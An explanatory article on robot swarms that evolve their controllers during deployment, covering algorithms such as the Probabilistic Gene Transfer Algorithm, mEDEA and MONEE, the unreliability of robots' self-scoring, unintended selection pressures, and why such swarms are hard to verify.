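# Robot swarms that keep evolving in the field, and how they can be tested

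## Swarms that learn after deployment

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate without a central controller, each reacting to what it senses nearby and to messages from its neighbours. Kuckling (2023), in *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics*, adds that no role in a swarm may depend on one particular robot, so the group can lose members and keep working. Researchers have proposed swarms for space exploration, search after disasters and agriculture. However, Kuckling knew of no real-world application in 2023, and *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) reports outdoor experiments in only 8% of 330 recent papers.

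A robot's controller is the program or neural network that turns sensor readings into actions such as a wheel speed or a turn. In evolutionary robotics the controller is usually a neural network, so a list of numbers (the strengths of the network's connections) is enough to specify it. Researchers call that list a genome. The biological term is partly apt because a robot can copy its genome, alter a few of the values and send the list to another robot. But unlike an animal, a robot can also load a different genome partway through its working life, which immediately changes its behavior but not its body.

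A fitness function is a formula that scores controllers so that they can be compared. It might count the objects a robot has collected and subtract something for each collision. However, the designer ultimately cares about collective behaviour, meaning what the swarm does as a whole. Nobody can program this behaviour directly. As Kuckling explains, the designer writes instructions for single robots, each of which senses only its own surroundings, and has to predict what will happen when many of them interact.

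### Finished before the mission

Most designers use offline design, in which the controller is complete before the swarm is deployed. Engineers write the controller by hand or use an algorithm to search for one, then test it, freeze it and copy it to every robot. An evolutionary search starts with a batch of candidate genomes and scores each one with the fitness function. It discards the poor ones and makes new candidates by mixing and slightly altering the good ones, repeating this for as many rounds as the budget allows. The search normally runs in simulation on a central computer, where trials are cheap and no robots can break.

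A controller that does well in simulation often does worse on real robots, because real wheels slip and real sensors are noisy. This loss of performance is called the reality gap. In one comparison that Kuckling reviews, covering five missions and 20 small wheeled robots, elaborate ways of evolving neural networks did about as badly on the real robots as a very simple network, at least when nobody took special measures against the gap.

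Engineers who test such controllers distinguish verification from validation. Verification means showing, by proof or test, that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation means showing that those requirements were the right ones, so that the system does what its users need where they will use it. For example, if warehouse robots must stay half a metre clear of the fire exit, engineers verify that the robots do so and validate that half a metre lets people out quickly enough.

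*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) describes how engineers tested a swarm with fixed software in a coarse simulation, in a detailed simulation and on real robots. They found violations of the required properties in all three. In a fire-exit scenario, the robots strayed into the marked zones at different rates in the detailed simulation and in reality. After feedback from the verification engineers, the designers added an explicit drop-off state to the robots' program. This kind of testing and repair works because the program does not change while people examine it.

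A frozen controller can be very capable. In *EgoSwarm*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught robots to cooperate using about 50 hours of recordings from people who wore cameras and other sensors on their heads while handling objects together. They first adapted an existing model that maps images and written instructions to movements so that it could control a single robot. They then trained a "teacher" network that could use a reconstruction of the whole group's activity, which no robot would have after deployment. Finally, they froze the teacher and trained a "student" network to reproduce its coordination from local information alone. Every robot runs the same student, using its own cameras, its recent history and short messages from its neighbours.

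Working in threes, the robots sorted laundry by handing garments along (80% success), loaded a box onto a cart and moved it (73.3%), and put a flexible wire harness in place (63.3%). These were household and industrial tasks, not outdoor work. Each task had 30 trials, and the robots succeeded in 65 of the 90, or 72.2%. When the team discarded 30% of the messages and added a delay of a tenth of a second, the average fell only to 66.7%. Liu and colleagues describe no learning during the trials, so the network was the same throughout. One can therefore treat 72.2% as a measurement of EgoSwarm and expect a similar rate from another 90 trials under the same conditions.

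Frozen controllers have worked outdoors too. Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs*, trained a controller in simulation and flew it on five drones at a time, indoors and outdoors, without communication between them. Only one drone knew the route. The other four followed it by staying near their neighbours and steering round obstacles. The team withheld each follower's position from its controller because a network that had learned to link map coordinates to actions would fail at a new site. Offline designers therefore have ways to prepare controllers for unfamiliar places, and any argument for learning after deployment has to compare it with these methods.

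### Evolution on the robots themselves

In online design, the robots change their controllers during the mission. The main way to do this in a swarm is embodied evolution, in which the robots themselves run an evolutionary search for controllers, without a central computer.

In *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics*, Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto (2018) define embodied evolution by three features. It is decentralised, meaning each robot measures its own performance and selects among the genomes it has received, with no authority choosing which to keep or combine. It is online, meaning controllers change while the robots work and continue to change after deployment. It is also parallel, meaning two or more robots try out controllers at the same time in the same environment and meet often enough to pass them on.

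Bredeche and colleagues treat the sending of controller values from one robot to another as a separate operation, alongside the scoring, selecting and altering of ordinary evolutionary computing. They call it mating, though genome exchange is a plainer term. Whether two robots exchange genomes depends partly on fixed rules, such as the range of their transmitters, and partly on how they behave. For example, a robot whose controller keeps it in a corner has few chances to send its genome.

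The word "embodied" can mislead, because the process changes only the robots' digital controllers, not their bodies. Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012), in *Embodied artificial evolution*, note the irony that the term developed around such systems. They suggest calling these "weakly embodied" and keeping "strongly embodied" for the evolution of physical things, such as robot bodies or bacteria.

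Robots can also evolve controllers on board without sending one another anything. *Embodied, On-line, On-board Evolution for Autonomous Robotics* (Eiben, Haasdijk and Bredeche, 2010) classifies the types of on-board evolution, and *An Algorithm for Distributed On-line, On-board Evolutionary Robotics* (Karafotias, Haasdijk and Eiben, 2011) defines them concisely. In encapsulated evolution, each robot keeps a private collection of genomes, tries them in turn and improves the collection alone. In distributed evolution, each robot carries a single genome and the population is all the genomes in the swarm, so the robots must exchange genomes to make progress. In a hybrid system, each robot has a private collection, but genomes also move between robots.

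Karafotias and colleagues compared encapsulated and distributed evolution on ten simulated robots. The encapsulated form ran a separate evolutionary process on each robot, while the distributed form ran one process with a population of ten. Neither clearly outperformed the other, though the distributed form gave steadier results and was less sensitive to its settings. The two also differ in safety, because a bad genome stays on the robot that produced it in an encapsulated system but can spread to others in a distributed or hybrid one. Bredeche and colleagues do not count encapsulated systems as embodied evolution.

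*Signaling and Social Learning in Swarms of Robots* (Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues, 2024) uses a newer and broader term, "decentralized learning and execution", for swarms whose robots learn and act at the same time, with no human or central computer involved in the learning. The term covers embodied evolution and would also cover robots that learned from one another by other methods. The opposite is "design then deploy", which includes hand-written controllers, offline evolution, and central training of controllers that the robots later run on their own. EgoSwarm used central training. Its robots act without central control, but all the learning took place on a single computing node with four graphics processors.

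### Reasons to let a swarm keep learning

The usual argument starts from ignorance of the site. Li, Gutierrez and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Foraging*, describe the problem for a standard algorithm that has robots collect objects and carry them to a central point. Designers typically tune it offline to one team size, one arena size and one distribution of resources. When conditions change, performance drops, and retraining takes a lot of computation. A swarm that went on evolving could in principle retune itself, both to a site that its designers misjudged and to one that changes during the mission. (Li and colleagues prefer a different remedy: they hand certain decisions to a general-purpose language model and do no further training.)

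Robots also break. Bredeche and colleagues point to work in which single robots recovered from hardware damage by quickly re-optimising their controllers, and a swarm might adapt to a bent wheel or a dead sensor in the same way. If one robot fails outright, the others continue the search.

Robots in the field may also lose contact with their base. *Facultative Swarming* (2026) lists warehouses with intermittent connections, disaster zones with damaged infrastructure and places where an adversary jams radio signals. An operator who cannot reach the robots cannot send them a better controller, so any improvement has to come from the robots. This argument is weaker than it looks, because jamming that cuts off the base may also cut off the messages robots use to exchange genomes. Choi and colleagues took jamming as a reason to do without communication entirely.

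Perhaps the best argument for letting swarms evolve after deployment is that it can avoid the reality gap, the drop in performance when a controller moves from a simulator to real robots. Robots that score their controllers on real ground with real sensors need no such transfer, though the gap disappears only if they evolve where they work. Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) made this argument in *Embodied Evolution*, but noted that if robots evolve in one place and work in another, their designers still have to ask which features of the first place matter.

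Evolving in the field also has drawbacks. Kuckling notes that the robots need computing power for the search as well as for the task, and that evolution takes long compared with a normal mission, which drains batteries and makes hardware failures more likely. Kuckling also notes that without safeguards the robots may damage themselves or their surroundings, especially early on. Karafotias and colleagues add that a robot trying out a bad controller does its job badly, however good the best genome in the swarm may be, a problem that offline designers do not face during a mission.

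Speed was one of the early attractions of evolving controllers on many robots at once. Watson and colleagues used an example from critics of evolutionary robotics, in which each candidate controller is tested on every combination of five parameters with four values each. That takes 1,024 trials per candidate. At 15 seconds per trial, evolving 100 candidates over 100 generations would take one robot about five years and 100 robots 18 days.

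Ficici, Watson and Pollack coined the term "embodied evolution" in 1999, and their first working system had eight robots. For roughly a decade, experiments used fewer than ten robots, mostly to speed up the search for a good individual controller. From about 2009, researchers aimed for collective behaviour instead. Bredeche and colleagues counted 32 such papers between then and their 2018 review, and some experiments after 2010 used a hundred or more simulated robots.

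### The problem for testing

The direction evolution takes matters much more once it shapes what the whole group does. Bredeche and colleagues warn that autonomous adaptation may develop in directions users do not need or want, and that users may be unable to monitor it in the settings where it is most useful. *Self-evolving Embodied AI* (2026) calls for collective verification, so that a local software change does not make the whole swarm unsafe.

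It is hard to see what such a verification would examine, because a test gives evidence about the controllers that ran in it. A team working offline deploys the controller it tested. In embodied evolution, the robots typically start from random genomes, so there may be no controller worth testing at the outset. If designers do supply a tested one, the robots start to replace it once the mission is under way. Developers can instead test the evolutionary process by running it many times and recording the results. Karafotias and colleagues ran theirs 20 times for each combination of task and settings, but they did so in simulation, and developers often want robots that learn in the field because nobody could model the field well enough beforehand.

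## How controllers are tried, copied and replaced

In embodied evolution, every robot runs its own copy of the same short program, and the evolutionary search is the combined effect of all the copies. Bredeche and colleagues give a generic version of this program that covers most published systems. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

```
load an initial genome
repeat forever:
    read the sensors and drive the motors
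    update the score of the current controller
    if it is time to mate (e.g. another robot is near):
        send own genome, with its score if there is one
        receive the other robot's genome and store it
    if it is time to replace (e.g. the trial is over):
        choose one or more parents from the stored genomes
        mix and mutate them to make a new genome
        load the new genome as the controller
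```

The robots are not synchronised, so one may load a new controller while its neighbour is halfway through a trial of an old one.

### The loop step by step

The loop begins with the controller turning sensor readings into motor commands, as in a robot that never learns. The robot then scores its controller using only what it can measure itself, though some swarms skip this step and evolve without a fitness function.

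When two robots exchange genomes, each sends its own and stores the other's. Many robots broadcast their genomes all the time over a short range, so any two that come close enough will exchange them. Some designers add a condition, such as a good score or a similar genome. In a few systems, a robot stops working for a while to collect genomes from robots that are still active.

A stored genome normally does not affect the robot's behaviour until the robot replaces the genome controlling its motors. A time limit, a counter that has run down or the arrival of a promising genome may trigger this replacement. The robot then picks parents from its store, usually by their scores, mixes their values (crossover) and changes some at random (mutation). The new genome takes control of the motors, and a new trial begins.

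Because of the random changes, the controller that takes over has usually never run on any robot before, so its first test takes place during the mission.

Designers can implement these steps quite differently. In Boumaza's *When Mating Improves On-line Collective Robotics* (2019), every simulated robot runs its controller for a fixed period. After a minimum time, the robot also starts to broadcast its genome and score, and throughout the period it stores the genomes it receives. At the end, it draws some of the stored genomes at random, mutates the best of them, loads the result and empties the store. The robot drops its old controller even if that controller outscored everything in the store, so a good controller leaves descendants only if other robots have received its genome. A robot that has received no genomes by the end of the period has nothing to load and stands still until one arrives.

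In the distributed algorithm of Karafotias and colleagues, robots can keep good controllers for longer. Once a controller has run for a minimum time, its robot can look for a partner. The robot compares two candidates, picks the one with the higher score, and mates with a probability equal to the partner's score divided by its own score times a constant. With the constant at 1, a robot that scores 10 mates half the time with a partner that scores 5, and every time with one that scores 10 or more. The new genome is the average of the two parents' genomes plus small random changes. It replaces the genome of the robot that started the exchange, while the partner keeps its own.

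### The Probabilistic Gene Transfer Algorithm

Watson and colleagues used a more compact scheme on the first robots to run embodied evolution. Their Probabilistic Gene Transfer Algorithm combines exchange, selection and replacement in one event, and the robots send only one gene (a single value in the genome) at a time.

Each robot keeps a number called its virtual energy, which is separate from its battery charge and stands in for a fitness score. It always lies between 10 and 255. In the 2002 experiment, robots had to reach a lamp. Each arrival added 127 to a robot's energy, up to the maximum, and each broadcast subtracted 1, whether or not another robot received it. *Population Dynamics in ARIEL Robotics Systems Featuring Embodied Evolution* (2026) says energy is still commonly used in place of fitness in such systems.

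To decide whether to send, a robot draws a random number from a range of about 0 to 255. If its energy is higher than the number, it picks one of its genes at random, adds 0, 1 or −1 with equal probability, and broadcasts the result together with the gene's position in the genome. The sender's own gene stays as it was. A robot that receives the broadcast makes a similar draw, but it accepts only if its energy is lower than the number. It then overwrites its own gene at that position. For a robot with energy E, this gives roughly:

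- chance of sending = E / 255
- chance of accepting = 1 − E / 255

When two robots are within range of each other, one with an energy of 200 and the other with 50, the stronger robot sends a gene with probability 0.78 and the weaker accepts it with probability 0.80, so the gene passes from strong to weak with probability 0.63. In the other direction, the weaker robot sends with probability 0.20 and the stronger accepts with probability 0.22, which gives 0.04. A gene is therefore about 15 times as likely to pass to the weaker robot as to the stronger one. If both robots had an energy of 200, the probability would be about 0.17 each way, so two good controllers would still mix, but more slowly.

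A robot that stops reaching the lamp gradually sends its genes less often. If it makes one draw on each pass through its program, its energy halves about every 177 passes. Even at the minimum energy of 10, a robot sends about 4% of the time, so a poor controller never entirely stops spreading its genes.

This scheme suits cheap robots with unreliable radios. A sender does not need to know which robots are nearby, how well they are performing or whether any received the message, and a lost message only delays the search. But the receivers' ability to refuse genes seems to matter. Watson and colleagues mention a simulation by Miguel Schneider-Fontán suggesting that good solutions do not last in the population without it.

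When robots send single genes, the controller changes gradually, which makes it harder to know what a robot is running. If two robots' controllers differ in all four of their genes, there are 14 possible blends that match neither robot, even before mutation. The weaker robot may run several of these blends as the genes arrive one by one, and nobody has scored them as controllers in their own right. When robots swap whole genomes instead, an inspector could at least list the controllers each robot has used, with start and end times and usually a score.

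### Eight robots and a lamp

Watson and colleagues tested the algorithm on eight robots, each 12 cm across, in a 130 by 200 cm pen with the lamp in the middle. An electrified floor supplied continuous power. The robots communicated by infrared and could exchange genes only when their bodies were less than about 4 cm apart.

A very small network steered each robot. One input was 1 if the left light sensor detected more light than the right and 0 otherwise, and the other was always 1. Each input was connected to both motors, giving four weights. The network could produce only two movements, one for each value of the light input, and evolution had to produce a pair that would bring the robot to the lamp.

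Each of the four weights was a whole number from −8 to 7, so there were 16⁴ = 65,536 possible controllers. Eight robots would need about 34 hours between them to try every controller once for 15 seconds. The experimental runs lasted 140 minutes.

Two important behaviours were fixed routines outside the evolving network. When a robot detected the infrared beacon above the lamp, one routine drove it to a random position and direction at the edge of the pen, where it started again. If its sensor readings stayed the same for too long, the other routine treated it as stuck and turned it by a random amount. The experiment therefore shows that the robots could evolve steering, but not that they could evolve a way out of a corner. The reset also gave them a fresh random start after every success, which robots in the field would not have.

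All the weights began at zero, which left the motors idle. New values could come only from mutations in broadcasts, so a robot out of range of the others could not have improved. The researchers therefore started the robots in a tight cluster at one end of the pen.

The researchers compared evolution with two sets of robots that did not evolve. One set had random weights, and the other had the best weights they could find by hand for a controller that curved left or right depending on which sensor detected more light. They ran the evolving and hand-designed robots six times each and the random ones twice, and counted how often the group reached the lamp.

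The evolving robots averaged four arrivals a minute within the first 20 minutes and eventually overtook the hand-designed ones. Watson and colleagues report, from a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, a probability of 0.935 that evolution outperformed the hand design. This test does not give the probability that one method is better than another, so the figure presumably corresponds to a p-value of about 0.065, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Each method also had only six runs. The results are good evidence that evolution could match a decent hand-made controller, but weaker evidence that it could beat one.

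In many runs the robots evolved a behaviour their designers had not thought of. They always turned in the same direction and varied only how tightly, looping towards the lamp. This path looks less direct than the hand-made one, but it seemed to work at higher speeds. The robots read their light sensors only now and then, so a fast robot on the direct path could overshoot before it detected that the lamp was on its other side. Watson and colleagues also offer other explanations, including differences between the robots' hardware and collisions with walls and other robots, but did not test which was right. Some robots evolved to approach the lamp in reverse.

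A desktop computer logged each arrival at the lamp, but the researchers could not trace how any of these solutions had spread, because the hardware could not monitor the exchange of genes.

### Why the scores are unreliable

Selection can only be as good as the scores it uses, and each robot has to score itself. This was easy in the pen because the beacon marked every success. Few tasks in the field have such a clear signal, and even an accurate count of successes can be a poor measure of how good a controller is.

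A controller's score depends partly on where its trial starts. Montanier and Bredeche (2009) point out in *Embedded Evolutionary Robotics* that the same controller might score quite differently on a narrow bridge than in the middle of an empty arena. In offline evolution, a simulator can start every candidate in the same position. In the field, as Karafotias and colleagues note, each trial begins wherever the last one ended. A bad controller that drives into a corner therefore lowers the next controller's score as well as its own. Other robots, whose controllers are also changing, may get in the way too.

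Bredeche and colleagues quote an argument by Nordin and Banzhaf, two early researchers in the field, that these unfair comparisons even out over time and that good solutions survive. That may well be true over a long search, but at any given moment a particular robot may be running a controller only because it had one easy trial.

Noise also makes the winning controllers look better than they are. Suppose ten controllers are equally good, but their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten scores will on average be about 15 points too high, even though the scoring favours no controller. This error grows as a robot compares more controllers.

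Researchers who evolve controllers in the laboratory can run new tests to check whether a winning controller was just lucky. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), an experiment with small robots called e-pucks, the best controller of each generation was chosen on only six episodes. The researchers then tested the winners from the last ten generations on 12 new episodes each and chose the one with the highest average. They measured that controller's performance on 100 further episodes. A robot that evolves during a mission would have to use working time for this retesting, and its surroundings might change before it finished.

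The Probabilistic Gene Transfer Algorithm also has the problem that a robot keeps its energy when it accepts a new gene, so its energy partly reflects controllers it no longer runs. Suppose a robot at energy 200 accepts a gene that ruins its steering, and it never reaches the lamp again. Unless another robot overwrites the bad gene, the robot will make 190 more broadcasts before its energy falls to the minimum, and about 48 of them will carry the bad gene or a slight variation of it.

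Watson and colleagues defended letting a robot keep its energy level when one gene in its controller changes. They argued that the new controller usually resembles the old one, so the old energy level is a reasonable first guess at how well the new controller performs, and the robot can take part in selection without waiting for a full trial. This argument is weakest when changing one value has a large effect, which is the kind of change a safety engineer would worry about. Karafotias and colleagues instead reset a controller's age to zero after each replacement, and the robot cannot mate again until the new controller has run for a minimum time.

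### Longer trials and repeated trials

The evaluation period is the time a robot runs a controller before scoring it. A longer period makes the score less noisy because where the robot happens to be matters less. But the robot also tries fewer controllers in the same time and runs each bad one for longer.

In *Improving CMA-ES convergence speed, efficiency, and reliability in noisy robot optimization problems*, Martin and Collins (2026) studied this trade-off for single machines such as powered exoskeletons, which help people walk. They modified CMA-ES, a widely used evolutionary algorithm in which one computer draws each batch of candidates, ranks them and shifts the next batch towards the best. Their version gives more evaluation time to candidates predicted to be hard to rank, mainly those that closely resemble another candidate, and less to the others. In four simulated problems, it converged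 24–65% faster than CMA-ES with the best fixed evaluation time. This method would be hard to use directly in a swarm, because the computer has the whole batch before the trials begin, while each robot has only the genomes it has received.

Montanier and Bredeche addressed the unequal starts more directly by adding a recovery period. Each new controller first drives unscored, which gives it a chance to get out of any bad position the last one left it in. On a real four-wheeled robot, they used 7 seconds of recovery and 7 seconds of scoring. The robot ran on its own for 70 minutes, enough for about 300 trials, and evolved controllers that avoided walls. However, half of its driving time produced no scores, and the method can't select against controllers that hit things only during recovery.

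Their robot kept one controller as champion and tested mutated versions of it as challengers. It also used re-evaluation, which meant occasionally retesting the champion and replacing its old score with the new one. A good champion could lose its place after an unlucky retest, but retesting kept bad controllers from staying champion for long after a single lucky trial. In one simulated run, a controller became champion at trial 126, and a retest at trial 132 showed that its winning score had been luck.

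Re-evaluation did not help when the champion was good but not the best available. In another simulated run, a champion took over at trial 180 and stayed until trial 538, through 64 retests, while the search made no progress. Montanier and Bredeche therefore changed the algorithm so that after seven retests the robot records the champion and starts again from a random genome. This makes sense for exploring more possibilities, but a robot at work would have to replace the controller with the best record of reliability with an untested one.

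The right amount of re-evaluation is not obvious. Karafotias and colleagues had robots spend 20%, 40% or 60% of their trials on retests in their encapsulated algorithm, in which each robot keeps a private collection of genomes. The robot combined the scores in a moving average that gave more weight to recent ones. Short trials seem to be good enough if the robot repeats them. Nearly all the settings that did best, or about as well as the best, used 40% or 60%, and most used the shortest trials available. Their distributed algorithm had no retests, and none of its best settings used the shortest minimum time.

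In *Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies*, Wang and Lu (2026) argue against testing each candidate repeatedly. With a fixed number of trials, averaging k tests per candidate reduces the noise only by a factor of the square root of k, but it reduces the number of generations by a factor of k. For example, 1,000 trials with ten candidates per generation allow 100 generations. Testing each candidate four times halves the noise but leaves only 25 generations.

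When the difference in performance between two candidates is halved, it takes about four times as many trials to tell them apart with the same confidence, and candidates become more alike as the search approaches a solution. Wang and Lu therefore prefer to test most candidates once and weight each by its estimated chance of being among the best. On standard test problems and several other tasks, this did better than the usual methods when the rankings were very noisy and trials were limited. When the rankings were already reliable, the unmodified standard algorithm did better.

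Differences in how long a wrong score lasts help reconcile these results. Wang and Lu worked with CMA-ES, which draws new candidates in every generation, so an overrated candidate distorts one update and is then discarded. A robot with a private collection of genomes may keep an overrated one indefinitely unless it tests that genome again. The Probabilistic Gene Transfer Algorithm falls in between, because a robot's energy runs down as it broadcasts, so the effect of past luck gradually fades without retests.

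As a successful genome spreads, it also gets tested repeatedly, because several robots run similar controllers in different places. Bredeche and colleagues point out that this helps to smooth out the noise. Mixing parents may help too. Boumaza tested versions in which a robot combines all the genomes in its store instead of picking one, on the theory that averaging makes a search less sensitive to selection errors. But each new host puts the controller in a new situation, among different neighbours, and Boumaza notes that a controller that did well on one robot may not survive on the next.

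## What evolution favours when robots grade themselves

Even a perfectly accurate score would not alone determine which controllers spread, because a robot must also keep running and meet others to pass on its genome. Suppose controller A collects ten objects per trial but stays in a remote corner and meets one robot, while controller B collects five and meets six. B may leave more descendants even if every robot that receives both genomes selects A's, because at least five of the robots B met never received A's genome.

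Selection pressure is everything that makes some genomes spread more than others, whether or not the designer intended it. Part of it comes from the fitness function and the rest from the environment, including obstacles, the energy supply, transmitter range and the other robots. The review by Bredeche and colleagues treats this environmental pressure as a basic difference from ordinary evolutionary computing, where a candidate's behaviour during its test affects its score but not which others it can mate with.

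In the lamp experiment of Watson and colleagues, the two kinds of pressure happened to favour the same robots. Every robot had to reach the same lamp, so those that did the task well also met others often. Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben (2014), in *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, warn that designers cannot count on this. A task may drain batteries or take robots out of communication range, so the robots that do it best may spread their genomes least.

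### Evolution with no fitness function

One way to see what the environment favours is to remove the fitness function altogether. Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues (2012), in *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*, did this with an algorithm called mEDEA (the "m" stands for "minimal" and the rest for the first four words of the title). Each robot does the following:

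1. It loads a random genome.
2. It drives around for a fixed lifetime, broadcasting its genome over a short range and storing any genomes it receives.
3. At the end of the lifetime, it deletes its own genome.
4. It picks one of the stored genomes at random, mutates it slightly, loads it, empties the store and goes back to step 2.
5. If the store is empty, it stays inactive until a passing robot sends it a genome.

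Selection occurs even when robots pick genomes at random, because a robot can only pick a genome that has reached it. Suppose each robot stores five genomes per lifetime and picks one. A genome that reaches ten robots then leaves two descendants on average (10 × 1/5), while one that reaches two robots leaves 0.4. Genomes that make their robots crash, run out of energy or sit in a corner reach fewer robots, so they tend to disappear even though nobody has scored them.

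This effect vanishes if every robot meets every other robot in each lifetime. All the genomes then have the same chance of being passed on, so the swarm's behaviour would drift at random. In a small arena, designers may have to limit how many genomes a robot can store.

Bredeche and colleagues ran mEDEA 100 times with 100 simulated robots. For the first 75 generations, moving cost no energy. Then, without warning, each robot began using one unit of energy per time step. A robot could store 400 units, enough for its lifetime of 400 steps, and each food item gave 100, so it needed about four items per lifetime to keep running. Food also grew back more slowly when more robots were active. An item took 400 steps to return with 50 active robots and 4,000 steps with 100. Even perfect coordination could not have kept 80 robots running.

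The number of active robots dropped after the change and then recovered as the few genomes suited to the new conditions spread. The whole swarm died out in only 3 of the 100 runs. Before the change, the evolved robots avoided obstacles but explored little. Afterwards they travelled long distances, and in some conditions they drove towards food they had detected. On average they gathered only about as much energy as they used, presumably because gathering more would have left less time to meet other robots. A designer who wanted them to build up a reserve would have had to add that goal.

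The low extinction rate is partly due to the simulator, which gave robots that ran out of energy enough for slightly more than one additional lifetime. They still had to wait for a new genome, but in the field somebody would have to recharge them.

It is also hard to tell whether the robots are improving without a fitness function, so the researchers held contests between old and new genomes. They drew one genome from each of ten generations, copied each into ten robots, switched off mutation and let the algorithm run for 100 generations. In more than 1,000 such contests, genomes from later generations generally took over more robots than early ones.

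### A landmark that became a meeting place

In another experiment, Bredeche and colleagues added an object they called a sun. Each robot received the sun's direction and distance, but the sun gave no energy and did not block the robots' way. Every 50 generations it moved to the other end of the arena. The researchers varied the number of robots from 10 to 80, tried three communication ranges and ran each of the 213 combinations 24 times.

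They then examined one run of each combination by hand. The robots had evolved to go towards the sun in 59% of these runs and away from it in 8%. In 3% there were two groups with different habits, in 10% the robots did something else, and in 20% the swarm died out. With 50 or more robots, 85% of the runs ended with every robot heading for the sun.

The likely reason is that the sun was a good place to meet. A robot that drove there found others to receive its genome, and the more robots gathered, the more recipients there were. Nobody had asked for this behaviour, and its only use was to spread genomes. In a real deployment, a bright window or a radio mast might have the same effect.

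The team also tried this on up to 20 real e-pucks, each about 7 cm across, in an empty arena of 280 by 230 cm. The e-pucks had no suitable short-range link, so the researchers imitated one with a camera system that tracked the robots and a Wi-Fi network that passed genomes only between those close together. The cameras also supplied the position of the sun. The robots ran the evolutionary algorithm on board, but this set-up would not have worked outside the laboratory.

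Real robots needed further changes. Each one stored only the first 17 genomes it received, because the arena was so small that it might meet all the others. A robot that had been inactive for five generations loaded a new random genome, so that the swarm could not die out. The researchers also used a simpler neural network so that evolution would take less time.

After 21 preliminary trials, they ran eight experiments of 30 to 45 minutes with similar settings and described one, which used 19 robots, in detail. During the first 400 seconds, 14 to 18 robots were active and many began to gather at the sun. The robots then stopped gathering there, and the number active fell to 8. Later it rose to 19, with most of them near the sun. When an experimenter moved the sun after 1,400 seconds, the number dropped to 14, then recovered to 18 as the robots slowly converged on the new position.

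The other seven experiments were similar, and all included periods with no shared behaviour. Bredeche and colleagues blame the small number of robots, since larger simulated swarms were more stable. The experiments show that mEDEA can run on real hardware and recover from a change, but also that a swarm of this size can lose a shared behaviour when nothing around it has changed.

### Adding a task

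A swarm that only keeps itself going is of little use to its owner, so several researchers have added a task to mEDEA. The simplest way is to send a score with each genome, as Boumaza's robots did. In *Comparison of Selection Methods in On-line Distributed Evolutionary Robotics*, Fernández Pérez, Boumaza and Charpillet (2014) tested how much weight the receiving robot should give the score. Their 50 simulated robots had to drive fast and straight without hitting anything or, in a second task, collect food.

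They compared four ways of choosing a genome from the store. With five genomes stored, the highest-scoring one has a 20% chance of being chosen if the robot picks at random, and 33% if the chance depends on rank. The chance is 40% if the robot draws two genomes and keeps the better one, and 100% if it always takes the best.

Even weak selection soon produced good performance, but stronger selection did better, especially in the food task. This is surprising because the scores are noisy and strong selection in ordinary evolutionary computing can make the candidates alike too early. Fernández Pérez and colleagues suggest that a swarm keeps its variety because each robot chooses from a different small set of genomes.

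Another variant corrects the score for local conditions. Steyven, Hart and Paechter (2017), in *An Investigation of Environmental Influence on the Benefits of Adaptation Mechanisms*, used a version of mEDEA in which each robot keeps track of the energy it has gained or lost since loading its genome. It then compares itself with the robots within range:

```
relative fitness = (own energy change − neighbours' average) / neighbours' standard deviation
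```

If a robot has gained 300 units where the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 100, its relative fitness is 2. A robot that has broken even also gets 2 if it is in a barren area where the average is −200 and the standard deviation is 100. The second robot may well have the better controller, which would not be clear from its raw score. But relative fitness can also be misleading, because a mediocre controller surrounded by very bad ones gets a high score and keeps it when its genome reaches another robot.

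Steyven and colleagues also had to choose the environment carefully. When food is plentiful, almost any controller survives and there is little pressure to improve, but when it is too scarce, the robots die before evolution can make progress. The team ran preliminary simulations to find conditions in which robots gained about as much energy as they spent, and then used three of them: 300 food tokens worth 1,150 units each, 625 tokens worth 625, and 1,150 tokens worth 425. An equal number of harmful tokens took away 400 units each. Designers of a swarm for an unknown site could not tune the site this way.

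### MONEE and its market

Haasdijk and colleagues combined mEDEA with one or more tasks in a system called MONEE (Multi-Objective and Open-Ended Evolution). A robot works for about 2,000 time steps and earns a credit each time it completes part of a task. It then stops for 200 steps and becomes an "egg". During this time, working robots that pass by send it their genomes and current credit counts. The egg then picks one of these genomes, and is more likely to pick one with more credits. It mutates that genome and starts work.

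A genome therefore has to pass two stages of selection. In the first, environmental stage, its robot must move around enough to reach eggs. In the second, the robot must have earned enough credits for the eggs to select it. The robot loses no credits by sending them, because the egg receives a copy.

Separating work from listening also closes a loophole. If robots sent and received genomes all the time, one that just turned on the spot could pass its own to every better robot that drove past.

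When there are several tasks, robots may all choose the easiest one. MONEE counters this with a market. Each egg totals the credits that its received genomes have earned for each task, and gives more weight to the scarcer credits. For example, if those genomes have earned 90 credits for green pucks and 30 for red ones, a red puck counts about three times as much as a green one. The egg needs no information about the rest of the swarm.

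The test used 100 simulated robots and 150 pucks of each colour, in 64 runs of a million time steps. MONEE's robots learned to collect pucks and gathered far more than robots running mEDEA, which only drove over them by accident. Collecting pucks did not make them worse at spreading genomes, since both systems levelled off at about 40 deliveries to eggs per 1,000 steps. At first, genomes spread mainly because their robots travelled far. Once nearly all the robots travelled far, the number of pucks they collected mattered more.

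The market made no significant difference when robots could collect both colours equally well. It mattered when the researchers slowed robots that mixed colours, by as much as half for an even mix. Without the market, most swarms then collected almost only one colour. With it, they collected roughly equal amounts of each, mainly because individual robots kept collecting both. Under very strong pressure to stick to one colour, the market failed too, and the swarm did not divide into balanced groups of red and green collectors.

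### Robots that shorten their own lives

MONEE's two stages can also conflict. In *Combining Conflicting Environmental and Task Requirements in Evolutionary Robotics*, Haasdijk (2015) made the pucks "poisonous", so each one a robot picked up cut its remaining lifetime by a fixed percentage. After three pucks, a robot that started with 1,000 steps left would have 729 if the cut were 10%, and 125 if it were 50%. Shorter-lived robots have less time to reach eggs, so one might expect evolution to produce robots that avoid pucks.

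Robots avoided harmful pucks when the eggs chose genomes at random, but kept collecting them when the eggs took the number of pucks into account. Per step of working life, they picked up pucks at almost the same rate with a 20% penalty as with none. The rate dropped noticeably only at a 50% penalty, and even then they collected far more than robots with harmless pucks and no task.

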